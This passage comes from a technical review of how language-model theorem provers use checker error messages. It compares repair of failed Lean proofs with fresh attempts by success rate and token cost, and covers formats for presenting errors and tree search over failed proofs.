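The comparison between repair and fresh attempts has a small flaw, because the repair runs did not include the instruction in their first prompt. Counting only runs whose first attempt failed makes little difference, and Qwen's repair is still 19.1 points behind. The fresh-attempt baseline is also somewhat uncertain, since an earlier set of 640 attempts per problem gave Qwen 67.1% instead of 62.8%. Three very hard problems account for most of the difference. On such a problem, one success in 640 attempts instead of none raises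 the estimated chance of solving it within 64 attempts from zero to 10%.

### Equal attempts are not equal costs

Comparing 64 repairs with 64 fresh attempts favours repair, because every repair prompt carries the history of earlier failures. The average number of tokens per attempt was:

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, repair with true messages | 9,144 | 1,640 | 10,784 |
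| Qwen, fresh attempt | 115 | 2,696 | 2,811 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, repair with true messages | 9,705 | 509 | 10,214 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, fresh attempt | 146 | 458 | 604 |

If all tokens count equally, a Qwen repair uses 3.8 times as many tokens as a fresh attempt, and a DeepSeek-Prover repair uses 17 times as many. A budget of 200,000 tokens allows about 71 fresh attempts by Qwen but only 18 or 19 repairs of average length. At this budget, repair trailed fresh attempts by 25.9 points for Qwen (2.4 to 50.4) and 73.5 for DeepSeek-Prover (53.5 to 89.8). The Qwen result is borderline, because the stricter randomization test gave p = 0.066.

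Input tokens usually cost less than output tokens, so this count may underrate repair. When Li and Li went to the opposite extreme and treated input as free, Qwen's repair about matched fresh attempts, with a difference of 0.4 points at 20,000 output tokens and an interval of about 18 points either way. DeepSeek-Prover's repair was still 28.2 points behind fresh attempts at 5,000 output tokens (interval 15.2 to 43.0).

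On average, a Qwen repair used 9,029 more input tokens and 1,056 fewer output tokens than a fresh attempt. A repair is therefore cheaper when an input token costs less than about 12% as much as an output token (1,056 / 9,029). DeepSeek-Prover's repairs used more of both, so on average they cost more than fresh attempts whatever the token prices.

Much of this token use comes from the long history. In the one-round experiment, a Qwen repair used 1,550 input tokens and 2,086 output tokens on average, while a fresh attempt used 120 and 2,476. A repair therefore used about 1.4 times as many tokens as a fresh attempt. These figures exclude the time Lean takes to check proofs. Including it would count against fresh attempts, because the same token budget produces more of them to check.

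### How much depends on the setup

Qwen's gain in the one-round experiment came mostly from fixing one kind of mistake. In 50 of the 167 problems, the failed proof used Lean 3 syntax, which puts a proof between `begin` and `end`. Lean 4 rejects this, usually by reporting `begin` as an unknown identifier. With such a proof in the prompt, Qwen tended to write more Lean 3, but the true error message often led it to switch to Lean 4. One successful repair kept the original steps and changed only the syntax.

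| Qwen's prompt | Failed proof in Lean 3: solved of 50 | Other problems: solved of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 31 | 14 |
| Failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| Failed proof and matched wrong message | 15 | 12 |
| Failed proof and true message | 25 | 15 |

On the other 117 problems, the success rate was 4.3 points higher with the true message than with the failed proof alone (−0.9 to 9.4), a difference that may be due to chance. On this evidence, the one-round experiment mainly shows that an error message can correct a model writing in the wrong version of the language. This is useful, but an engineer could make the same correction by naming the version in the prompt.

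The 64-attempt experiment does not have this problem, because Lean 3 errors made up less than 1% of the failures in its repair runs. Among the runs that did not begin with a Lean 3 proof, repair succeeded in 44.4% with true messages and 20.5% without. The experiment is therefore the better evidence that Qwen used the content of the messages, even though it covers only 11 problems. Li and Li also used four of these problems while developing their prompts, but that should affect all the conditions alike.

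Another 30 of the one-round problems were impossible to solve. Their statements use a notation for sums that the current version of Mathlib no longer accepts, so all 6,360 attempts at them failed. Including these problems makes every difference look smaller. Without them, the effects grow by about a fifth and the conclusions stay the same. For Qwen, the true message then leads the matched wrong one by 9.5 points, and repair trails fresh attempts by 3.6 points.

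Some error messages were less useful to DeepSeek-Prover because Mathlib had changed. The model's developers had evaluated it with a 2024 version of the library, while Li and Li used one from 2026. In 18 of its failed proofs, Lean reported an unknown name, and all 18 were old names of lemmas that Mathlib had since renamed. For example, `add_right_neg` is now `add_neg_cancel`, but the error message does not include the new name. With the failed proof and the true message in the prompt, the model used the rejected name again in 94% of its attempts at these problems. A library search might have made the same messages useful.

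The renamed lemmas cannot fully explain the result, because most of DeepSeek-Prover's failed proofs had other errors. The wrong-message control was also weak for this model. In 37 of the 137 problems, the matched wrong message was identical to the true one, often because both reported the same unreadable notation. Without these problems, the difference between true and matched wrong messages is still zero, with an interval of 5 points either way. Only 44 of the 137 problems were solved in at least one condition, so the test had little chance of finding a small benefit.

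Qwen might make better use of an error message with its thinking mode on, since it could work out what went wrong before writing the next proof. Li and Li came closest to testing this when they had Qwen first write a short critique of the failed proof. When the prompt contained this critique instead of the failed proof and error message, Qwen solved 42 problems, about as many as with fresh attempts, but a short critique is a poor substitute for long reasoning. The study also did not test models trained for repair or agents that summarize their history, and it included only problems on which first attempts nearly always failed.

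An early version of the checking software missed some of Lean's warnings about `sorry` and counted 224 incomplete Qwen proofs as successes. Only seven of these came from prompts that contained a failed proof, so the mistake mostly inflated the results for fresh attempts and similar conditions. Li and Li corrected the results and rechecked the 7,217 remaining successes, all of which passed.

Putting a model's own failed proof in the prompt without an error message lowered success for both models, in one round and over 64 attempts. True error messages helped Qwen repair its proofs, and in the longer experiment this benefit extended beyond Lean 3 syntax. No form of repair showed an advantage over fresh attempts when the number of attempts or tokens was equal.

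The last of these is weaker than a finding that repair is worse. Repair was much worse for DeepSeek-Prover, but for Qwen over 64 attempts the interval runs from 41.8 points worse to 5.3 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. From the one-round results, which allow a tighter limit, Li and Li estimate that none of 16 feedback conditions, taken together, would beat fresh attempts by more than about 6 points, or 7.3 without the unreadable problems.

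Specialized provers may also be able to use error messages, since DeepSeek-Prover is only one small model and was working with an unfamiliar library. Messages may still help without the failed proof, because a benefit of a few points would fit the data.

### Two studies of program repair

Controlled studies of ordinary program repair, where the feedback is test results instead of error messages from a proof checker, have found a similar pattern. Their findings conflict on whether the content of the test results matters.

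Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks, allowing up to eight retries after a failed first attempt. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task (fresh attempts) | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and bare failure notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |

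The test results gave the failing input, the expected value and the actual value, but they raised scores by at most 2.6 points over a bare failure notice, and none of these differences were statistically significant. Including the failed program in the prompt lowered the two smaller models' scores by 6 to 7 points. With the failed program in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. As in the Lean experiments, unrelated material did not cause a similar drop, and adding two solved programs from other tasks made no measurable difference.

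The loss was smaller for models that were better at the task to begin with. Verma repeated the test with two DeepSeek-Coder models and an unquantized version of the smallest Qwen model. A model that solved 20% of the tasks at the first attempt lost 13.8 points from seeing its failed program, while one that solved 71% lost 1.9. Verma attributes this to a better model's failed program being a better starting point. If this also holds for proofs, it would help explain the large losses in the Lean experiments, where the models almost never solved the problems at the first attempt. But the pattern comes from only six model configurations.

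*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found that the content of test results did matter. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 cases in which a model had already failed a task eight times. Each condition gave the model four more attempts. To control for message content, one condition replaced the true list of failed tests with a list of generic programming requirements that had the same number of items.

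The model solved 26 of the 290 cases with fresh attempts, and the same number when given the failed program with its true test results. It solved 11 when given the failed program with the generic list, 8 with the failed program alone, and 15 with the true results alone. Adding the true test results therefore offset the harm from showing the failed program, much as error messages did for Qwen in Lean, but did not improve on fresh attempts.

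Although the two methods tied, they mostly solved different cases. Both solved six, and each solved 20 that the other missed. Repair solved ten more cases than fresh attempts on near misses, where an earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests. It solved eight fewer where no earlier program had passed any visible tests. İşcan noticed this pattern only after the experiment. In later tests on the near misses, giving the model its own code and its execution trace worked no better than giving it filler of the same shape.

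The disagreement over message content may be smaller than it looks. In İşcan's main sample, true test results beat the generic list by 5.2 percentage points, with an interval of 1.7 to 8.8. Verma's gain of 2.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model falls inside that range, although Verma's smallest model gained nothing. The studies also differed in their tasks and prompts. Verma included every task a model had failed once, while İşcan required eight failures and listed up to six failed tests in the prompt.

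İşcan's positive result is uncertain. The generic list had as many items as the true results but differed in exact length and vocabulary. In a second sample of 60 cases, the true results did slightly worse than the generic list, by four cases. Li and Li also cite a second study by İşcan that found no confirmed benefit from message content.

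## How to present the failure to the model

After a failed attempt, the software running a repair loop has to add the checker's output to the next prompt in some form. It can include every error or only the first, print the errors after the proof or beside the lines they refer to, add the open goals, reword or classify the messages, and cut anything too long. Few researchers have tested these choices on formal proofs, so some of the best evidence comes from ordinary programming.

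The earlier proof that names a fact `kye` and then refers to it as `key` can illustrate the main formats. The simplest is the proof followed by Lean's log:

```
theorem both (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) :
    a + a = b + b ∧ b + b = a + a := by
  have kye : a + a = b + b := by rw [h]
  constructor
  · exact key
  · exact key.symm

both.lean:5:10: error: unknown identifier 'key'
both.lean:6:10: error: unknown identifier 'key.symm'
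```

The software can instead put each message under the line where Lean reported it, which changes only the end of the proof:

```lean
  · exact key
    -- error: unknown identifier 'key'
  · exact key.symm
    -- error: unknown identifier 'key.symm'
```

It can also add the goal and hypotheses at each of these points:

```lean
  · exact key
    /- error: unknown identifier 'key'
       a b : Nat
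       h : a = b
       kye : a + a = b + b
       ⊢ a + a = b + b -/
  · exact key.symm
    /- error: unknown identifier 'key.symm'
       (same hypotheses)
       ⊢ b + b = a + a -/
```

All three prompts include the proof, so they all contain the misspelt name. But adding the goals puts the name right beside the error, along with a statement identical to the goal, so the model no longer has to infer what `key` was supposed to prove.

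### Which errors to include

The two errors in this example have the same cause, so one of them is enough to find the typo. But a model given only the first might correct line 5 alone and need another round for line 6.

A syntax error often causes the error messages that come after it. For this reason, *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the paper on the Lean agent AxProverBase, counts only the first error in each failed proof. It also notes that bad imports, syntax errors and unknown names typically stop Lean before it checks the proof, whereas failed tactics and unsolved goals usually appear only once Lean can interpret the surrounding code. A reasonable rule would be to show a syntax or import error alone but several failed tactics together. None of the studies in this section compares such a rule with showing the model every message.

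Designers also have to decide what to do with errors from earlier rounds. *OProver* keeps only the latest failed proof and its messages, so the prompt stays about the same length in every round. An old error can also mislead the model once the proof state has changed, which is why COPRA kept a separate list of failed tactics for each state. In Moalla and colleagues' system, which can work on a problem for days, the model continues from a summary of its progress and failed approaches.

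### Where to put the messages

In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) directly tested where to put Lean's messages. They trained Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B, a model for writing Lean proofs, to repair failed proofs presented in two formats. One format put all the messages after the proof, and the other put each message at the line Lean had reported, between two special markers. The test allowed one proof attempt and one repair for each of 477 miniF2F problems.

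| Format | Solved after one pass through the training data | Solved after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages after the proof | 272 | 246 |
| Messages at the failing line | 279 | 284 |

After two passes, the model trained on inline messages solved 38 more problems (8% of the set) than the model trained on messages at the end. Most of this gap arose because the latter solved 26 fewer problems after its second pass through the same data than after its first. Li and colleagues argue that messages at the end obscure where the failure happened, but this does not explain the decline. After one pass, the two models differed by only seven problems, which could easily be chance.

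The original model solved 277 problems with two fresh attempts, so even the better format gained only seven problems over a second fresh attempt. Because the totals include problems solved at the first attempt, they don't show how many failed proofs each model repaired.

A frozen model might respond differently, since it wasn't trained on the markers. The closest evidence for frozen models is the large gain from Laurel's placeholder in Dafny. But that placeholder marked where to add an assertion, which is more useful than marking where the verifier reported the error.

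If the messages stay at the end, their line numbers have to match the proof in the prompt. They often won't if the software adds imports or settings before running Lean but leaves them out of the prompt. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) had this problem in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, a study of ordinary programs, because their software inserted a setting on line 2 of each file. They kept that line blank in the model's copy so that the numbers matched.

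Inline messages make this unnecessary, but they require the failed proof to be in the prompt, and a model may copy it.

### Whether to add open goals

Some messages, such as "unsolved goals", already include the goal. It can completely change the meaning of the message, as in an example from Li and colleagues. The theorem states that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number n. The failed proof tried to show that 4ⁿ⁺¹ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12, using induction on the whole exponent, `n + 1`. Such an induction starts from an exponent of zero, where the claim is false because 4⁰ is 1. Lean simplified this case to `False` and reported an unsolved goal:

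```
case zero
n : ℕ
h4 : n + 1 ≥ 1
⊢ False
```

The message "unsolved goals" on its own suggests that the proof is missing a step, but the goal shows that no further step can complete it. The model would have to derive a contradiction from the true statement that n + 1 is at least 1.

Kimina-Expert, an 8-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained for repair, wrote that it should not be trying to prove `False`. It then misidentified the base case as n = 0, where the exponent is 1 and the claim holds. It still replaced the faulty induction with a new proof by induction on n, which Lean accepted.

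An example like this shows how a goal can help, but the experiments are much less clear. *What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?* (Ammanamanchi, 2026) compared several versions of a Lean agent on 100 tasks. A single attempt at each task solved none, and the best of eight independent attempts solved 3. With compiler feedback over eight steps, the agent solved between 5 and 8 in four runs with Gemini. Ammanamanchi calls the effect of adding the remaining proof state "useful but mixed".

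These counts are too small to support firm conclusions. Even in the most favourable case, where the best run solved the same three tasks as independent sampling and five more, a sign test on the five extra tasks gives p = 0.06. All four runs solved more tasks than sampling, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent evidence because they used the same 100 tasks and the same baseline. Any effect of the proof state would have to show up within a handful of tasks.

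Giving the agent more information through extra tools and retrieved lemmas did not reliably improve its performance. It mostly changed what the agent looked up and which tasks it solved. In many failed runs, the agent kept gathering information and never used it to produce a final proof.

*AutoformBench* (2026) reports a much larger effect from Lean feedback as a whole. On a panel of 72 problems, agents solved 36 to 45 with their tools. Without the two tools for running Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1. But an agent without these tools also can't check whether its proof works, so the result doesn't isolate the value of seeing the goals.

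*Certifying Failed Lean Proof-Agent Searches with Exact Replay* comes closer to answering that question. It starts from 74 failed searches in which replaying the same tactics could not produce a proof. A method that used the goals left unproved at the dead ends repaired 16 of the searches, compared with 12 for a control that used only the statement to be proved. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.227), and the paper calls it "directional rather than decisive".

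### ShannonProver: working out which lemmas apply

Software can print the goal and also work out what the model could do with it. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) does this for EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. In trial runs, an agent that saw only EasyCrypt's goals and errors often chose the right lemma, failed to write it in a form that EasyCrypt accepts, and dropped it after a few rejections. The names in a goal could also mislead the agent. In one run, two names led it to an unrelated lemma about random oracles, which it spent the rest of the run trying to apply.

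ShannonProver's "proof-state compiler" is a program with no language model in it. It analyses each new proof state together with the project's files and gives the agent the results. If the agent has not yet chosen a lemma, the program lists those whose form matches the goal, without ranking them. It compares the structure of the statements rather than their names, which should prevent mistakes like the one with the random oracles.

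If the agent has chosen a lemma but applied it incorrectly, the program tries to complete the command. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the agent has to prove that a procedure is lossless, meaning that it terminates with probability 1. The procedure calls another one, and the project contains a lemma, `Alossless_F`, which covers that call for any module X whose function `f` is lossless. The agent chooses this lemma and leaves both of its arguments blank:

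```
call (Alossless_F _ _).
```

EasyCrypt rejects the command because it can't infer which module X stands for. An agent with only the error message has to search the project files for the answer. The proof-state compiler finds it by comparing the lemma with the call in the goal. It then submits the corrected command, in which M stands here for the module's full name:

```
call (Alossless_F (<: M) _).
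```

The remaining blank stands for a proof that M's function `f` is lossless. If a hypothesis states exactly this, the program fills the blank with that hypothesis. Otherwise it leaves the blank, and EasyCrypt turns it into a new goal for the agent. The program never replaces the lemma the agent chose, and if several completions are possible, it lists them for the agent to choose from. It also shows each error only while the agent is at the proof state where the error occurred.

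Ma and colleagues tested the program with Claude Opus 4.8 on a sample of 40 lemmas. The baseline agent received only the new goal or the error message after each tactic. On the lemmas that both versions proved, they measured how many of the agent's new tactics EasyCrypt rejected and what share of the agent's spending went on consecutive rejected tactics.

The rejection rate was similar with and without the proof-state compiler, but with it the share of spending on rejected tactics fell sharply for all three kinds of lemma in the sample. The agent spent less to recover from its mistakes.

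On lemmas that required an invariant, the rejection rate was noticeably higher with the program than without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent tried stronger invariants because it could see more of what was available, and some of these failed at first. The baseline agent more often chose a weak invariant that EasyCrypt accepted immediately but that made the rest of the proof harder. If they are right, a lower rejection rate does not always mean that the agent is choosing better invariants.

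The size of the saving is somewhat uncertain, since the share of spending on errors can fall just because the agent spends more on other things. The experiment also leaves out lemmas that only one version could prove. And because the proof-state compiler suggests lemmas, fills in arguments and submits commands, the results can't show how much of the benefit came from better error reporting.

Ma and colleagues' complete system also splits theorems into lemmas and searches several branches at once. They report that it proved the security of ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme used on the web, in 5 hours for about $420, compared with 8 hours for Claude Opus 5 using its standard command-line tool.

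### Whether to reword or classify the message

Lean's error messages fall into a small number of types. Li and colleagues grouped the errors from Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B on the miniF2F test problems, ignoring variable names and other details. Three types made up 52% of the errors: `linarith` failures, unknown identifiers and unsolved goals. They argue that a model can therefore learn repairs that work across problems.

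The chances of a repair also vary with the type of message. Li and colleagues tracked the errors of Goedel-Expert, a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained for repair, on miniF2F problems that the original model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. They counted an error as fixed if the repair resolved it, even if the whole proof still failed.

| Message | Share of all errors | Fixed by a repair |
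|---|---|---|
| Unsolved goals | 23.83% | 0.34% |
| `linarith` failed | 19.79% | 0.07% |
| `omega` failed | 10.92% | 0.12% |
| Unknown identifier | 1.93% | 1.38% |
| Type mismatch | 1.65% | 0.81% |
| Failed to synthesize | 1.32% | 4.04% |

"Failed to synthesize" usually means that Lean could not find a structure it needed, such as an ordering on a type. This error and the wrong names have a fairly local cause, and the model fixed them more often. Failures of `linarith` made up a quarter of the errors in the training data, so lack of practice does not explain the model's poor record on them. All the rates are low because the problems were hard. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, likewise found that giving models the compiler's messages for C programs reduced local errors. On the tasks where this helped, undefined references fell by 87% and syntax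 errors by 75%.

The model should still receive the original message, even when errors are sorted into categories. The label "type mismatch" leaves out the two types, which the model usually needs to make the repair. The Verus systems AutoVerus and KVerus classify errors to select instructions or documentation, but they still include the original message. This seems the safest use of a category. *OProver* uses no categories and reports no comparison that supports this choice.

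A more ambitious kind of rewording is to have another model explain the error, but the evidence for it is weak when the model doing the repair has no special training. Li and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to assist Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B with its second attempt at the 477 miniF2F problems. This solved 280 problems in total, compared with 277 for two fresh attempts. In Li and Li's experiments, replacing the failed proof and error message with Qwen's own critique brought no advantage over fresh attempts.

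An explanation can also introduce new mistakes, as Kimina-Expert's account of the base case shows. Adding an explanation to the original message is therefore safer than replacing the message with it. Explanations may be more useful as training data.

### How much detail to keep

Compiler developers have traditionally kept error messages short because people skim long ones. Krishnamurthi and Flatt tested whether language models do better with more detail. They modified Shplait, a teaching language whose compiler infers the types in a program. From ten working programs they made 60 faulty ones, each with a single type error, and gave a model one of four kinds of feedback:

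- **Failed tests only.** The type checker was off, and the model saw the expected and actual results of each failed test.
- **Type conflict.** The message named the two types that did not fit together, such as a number and a list of numbers.
- **Conflict and location.** The message also showed the expression where the compiler had detected the conflict.
- **Full chain.** The message also listed the other expressions that had led the compiler to the conflict, with their locations.

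In the last three conditions, the model also saw test results once its program passed the type checker. It had ten runs at each faulty program in each condition. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with a program that passed all the tests.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
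| Type conflict | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
| Conflict and location | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| Full chain | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

More detail about the type error helped in every column, although Haiku gained little with the original names because it already fixed nearly every program. Krishnamurthi and Flatt also replaced all the names with meaningless ones, which made the task harder. The bare type conflict then did worse than failed tests, so a short message from the type checker is not always better than concrete examples of wrong results. A bug sometimes added a location to the bare conflict.

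Successful runs typically needed only one edit, so the extra detail seems to have helped the models guess the cause correctly at the start rather than work towards it over several rounds. It also added few input tokens. Qwen used an average of 7,380 per run with the full chain and 7,177 with a single location.

The averages hide large differences between programs. One program called `cons`, which adds an element to a list, where it needed `append`, which joins two lists. Qwen fixed the error in all ten runs when the message gave the location, but in only two with the full chain. On another program, a queue, it failed in all ten runs with the location and succeeded in all ten with the full chain. A longer message can include the true source of the error, but also several correct expressions that distract from it.

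Krishnamurthi and Flatt report a highly significant trend for Qwen (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸). Their test treats ten runs on the same faulty program as separate cases, so the result is better evidence about these 60 programs than about type errors in general. They call the work preliminary and warn against generalizing from it.

The results probably carry over best to Lean's type mismatches, where the cause can also be well before the line that Lean marks. Lean's usual message already gives both types and a location, and it is unclear whether a longer trace of Lean's reasoning would help further. The results are less relevant to failed tactics, because each Shplait program needed only one small edit to work, whereas a failed proof may be missing an idea that no description of the failure can supply.

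A single round of feedback on a Lean proof is rarely long enough to need cutting. Li and colleagues ran a search that mixed fresh attempts with repairs and showed the model only one failed proof at a time. On PutnamBench, the prompts averaged 3,560 tokens, about as long as the model's replies. Prompts usually become very long when they include many earlier attempts, as in Li and Li's experiments.

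Repeated text is the safest part of the feedback to cut. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a program that writes goals and errors into a Lean proof as comments. The program removes repeated hypotheses and attaches each proof state to a source line instead of printing one for every nested tactic, but it leaves error messages intact.

Removing hypotheses that look irrelevant is riskier. In the proof with the misspelt name, the only name in the error message is `key`. A filter that kept only the hypotheses named in the message would remove `kye`, which shows what went wrong.

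### Evidence and convention

The best-supported default is to give the model the checker's original text, with its location and all its detail, at the line where the error occurred, but the evidence for this is limited. The evidence on placement comes from one small model trained on each format, and that on detail comes from short programs with one type error each. ShannonProver adds some support for having ordinary software find the applicable lemmas and fill in their arguments, at least as a way to reduce the work lost to each mistake.

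Adding the open goal is sensible when the error message omits it, because the goal takes few tokens and can reveal a hopeless step. The experiments in Lean have not yet shown that adding it reliably helps.

The other choices are matters of convention: whether to show the first error or all of them, whether to mark messages with comments or special markers, and which hypotheses to drop. Developers can test these choices on their own model and problems, but they need enough problems to distinguish a better format from chance variation. Changing only a string of random words in the prompt shifted Li and Li's scores by several problems.

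## When to repair and when to start again

After a failed attempt, the software running a repair loop can spend the next part of its budget on a repair or on a fresh attempt. Suppose a fresh attempt costs c_f and succeeds with probability p_f, while a repair of the failed proof costs c_r and succeeds with probability p_r. Repair is the better use of the next unit of budget only if

p_r / c_r > p_f / c_f.

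The resources used by a repair and a fresh attempt can be measured in tokens, money or time, as long as the unit is the same for both. A repair that uses 1.4 times as much as a fresh attempt is the better choice only if it is more than 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

In a hypothetical example, a fresh attempt at a theorem uses 3,000 tokens and succeeds 4% of the time. A repair uses 4,200 tokens because its prompt includes the failed proof and the error messages, so it must succeed more than 5.6% of the time to be worthwhile. It is more likely to do so when the failed proof is nearly right and only misspells a lemma than when the proof depends on a false intermediate claim.

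| Next step | Chance of success | Tokens | Expected successes per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 4% | 3,000 | 1.3 |
| Repair of the nearly correct proof | 30% | 4,200 | 7.1 |
| Repair of the misguided proof | 1% | 4,200 | 0.2 |

Now suppose that one failed proof in ten is nearly correct and the rest are misguided. A loop that repairs every failed proof once before starting again gets 1.1 successes per 100,000 tokens, fewer than the 1.3 from fresh attempts alone. A loop that repairs only the nearly correct proofs gets 2.0. Repair can therefore look useless on average even when some proofs are well worth repairing. Li and Li found no advantage for repair over fresh attempts, but they did not select the most promising failed proofs to repair.

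In practice, the probabilities are unknown and change as the loop runs. Fifty failed attempts at a theorem suggest that p_f is low, which makes repair more attractive. A failed repair may still improve the proof, so the value of a repair includes the chance that a later one will succeed.

### Repairing single tactics

In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute repair uses in a search that builds Lean proofs one tactic at a time. At each proof state, a small model proposes K tactics. When Lean rejects one, a larger model trained for repair receives the proof state, the rejected tactic and the error message, and proposes a replacement.

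On 1,990 theorems from the LeanDojo benchmark, allowing one repair per rejected tactic produced 38 to 77 more proofs, depending on K. With K = 8, the success rate rose from 34.8% to 38.7%, but the average time per theorem rose from 200 to 367 seconds.

Deng and colleagues compared searches with and without repair under the same time limit and found that repair proved more theorems at almost every limit. But both searches used the same K, and a search that has run out of tactics can't use the remaining time. The extra time could instead go towards a larger K. Their results for different values of K let us compare repair with a larger K, and the last column below is calculated from their success rates and average times.

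| Tactics per state (K) | Theorems gained per added second, from one repair | Theorems gained per added second, from a larger K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 11 (K = 3) |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.9 (K = 5) |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.2 (K = 8) |
| 8 | 0.5 | Not tested |

Repair did better at K = 1, although that result depends on a difference of only 0.6 seconds in average time. At K = 3 and K = 5, proposing more tactics was the better use of time. Its lead shrank as K grew, so repair might overtake it at K = 8 or above.

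A second repair of the same tactic was rarely worthwhile. The first repair accounted for 84% to 96% of the gain from three repairs. At K = 8, the second repair raised the number of theorems proved by two and took another 83 seconds per theorem.

The chance of a successful repair also depended on the error. With K = 8, a single repair produced a tactic that Lean accepted in 6.2% of cases. The rate was 14.6% for tactics that had made no progress and 5.4% for unknown identifiers, but only 1.8% for type mismatches. Type mismatch messages are unusually specific, so a specific message does not guarantee an easy repair.

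### Compile to Compress: searching over failed proofs

In *Compile to Compress*, Li and colleagues applied a similar rule to whole proofs. Their method relies on many failed proofs producing the same few error messages, which is true of both provers they tested, Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. The table shows the most common messages as a percentage of all errors. Each column adds up to just over half, and a dash means the message was not among the most common.

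| Message | Kimina, miniF2F | Goedel, miniF2F | Kimina, PutnamBench | Goedel, PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `linarith` failed | 22.6 | 9.4 | 8.1 | – |
| Unknown identifier | 16.3 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Unsolved goals | 13.6 | 18.9 | 11.3 | 14.8 |
| Tactic failed, nested error | – | – | 16.8 | 29.8 |
| `omega` failed | – | – | 13.5 | – |
| Failed to synthesize | – | 11.5 | – | – |
| Tactic failed, the left-hand side… | – | 7.7 | – | – |

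Proofs with the same message may still need different repairs, because a message such as "unsolved goals" can have many causes.

Li and colleagues also argue that the latest proof contains whatever progress the earlier attempts made. Each repair prompt therefore includes only that proof and its messages, so the prompt stays short however many repairs came before.

**Random tree search.** The search stores its attempts in a tree with the theorem at the root. At each step, it picks the root or one of the failed proofs, all with equal probability. If it picks the root, the model makes a fresh attempt, which is added as a branch from the root. Otherwise, the model tries to repair the chosen proof, and the result is added as a branch from that proof.

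When the search makes its i-th attempt, the tree contains the root and i − 1 failed proofs, so the chance of a fresh attempt is 1/i. The expected number of fresh attempts among n is therefore

H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For 64 attempts this is about 4.7, and the other 59 or so are repairs. To compare this search with fresh attempts alone, Li and colleagues assume that every repair of a given theorem has the same chance of success, P_repair, and every fresh attempt has the chance P_fresh. The search then solves the theorem with a probability of roughly

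1 − (1 − P_fresh)^(H_n) × (1 − P_repair)^(n − H_n),

compared with 1 − (1 − P_fresh)^n for fresh attempts alone. The search does better exactly when P_repair > P_fresh, which is the cost rule for attempts of equal cost.

**The value function.** Random search spends as much on hopeless proofs as on promising ones. Li and colleagues therefore trained a value function, a version of the prover that reads the repair prompt and returns a score instead of a proof. It learned from pairs of nodes in earlier search trees, using two rules:

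- On a path that led to an accepted proof, prefer the later node to the earlier one.
- Prefer the root to any failed proof that is not on such a path.

Suppose a search produced a failed proof A, repaired it into another failed proof B, and repaired B into an accepted proof. It also produced a failed proof D, and every repair of D failed. The pairs then rank B above A, A above the root, and the root above D. The root's score thus separates proofs worth repairing, which score higher, from those worth abandoning.

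The search picks each node with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. For example, if the only nodes were A, the root and D, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the search would repair A 67% of the time, make a fresh attempt 24% of the time and repair D 9% of the time. Li and colleagues used the new search trees to create more pairs, then trained the value function again. Some pairs will be misleading, because a promising proof ranks below the root if its few repairs happened to fail.

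### Results at equal budgets

Li and colleagues compared these searches with fresh attempts by the original models. They also included versions of the models that they had trained further on correct proofs without any repairs. Every method had the same number of attempts. The table gives the number of problems solved out of the 660 in this version of PutnamBench.

| Model and method | miniF2F, 64 attempts | MathOlympiadBench, 64 attempts | PutnamBench, 64 attempts | PutnamBench, 256 attempts |
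|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina, fresh attempts | 77.5% | 7.8% | 10 | 10 |
| Kimina trained on correct proofs, fresh attempts | 75.4% | 7.8% | 12 | 16 |
| Kimina trained on repairs, random search | 81.2% | 8.6% | 17 | 21 |
| Kimina trained on repairs, value function | 82.0% | 8.6% | 20 | 25 |
| Goedel, fresh attempts | 84.4% | 14.7% | 32 | 41 |
| Goedel trained on correct proofs, fresh attempts | 84.8% | 12.5% | 28 | 44 |
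| Goedel trained on repairs, random search | 84.4% | 30.3% | 63 | 104 |
| Goedel trained on repairs, value function | 86.9% | 34.4% | 63 | 110 |

Goedel made large gains on the two harder benchmarks, and most of them came without the value function. On PutnamBench, the value function added no solved problems at 64 attempts and six at 256.

These comparisons combine the effects of training and search. To separate them, Li and colleagues also ran random search with the original Goedel model. All results in the next table are for 64 attempts.

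| Goedel version and method | ProofNet | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fresh attempts | 15.6% | 14.7% | 32 |
| Original, random search | 26.4% | 25.6% | 46 |
| After a first round of training on repairs, random search | 26.4% | 26.1% | 47 |
| After further training on its own repairs, random search | 23.7% | 30.3% | 63 |

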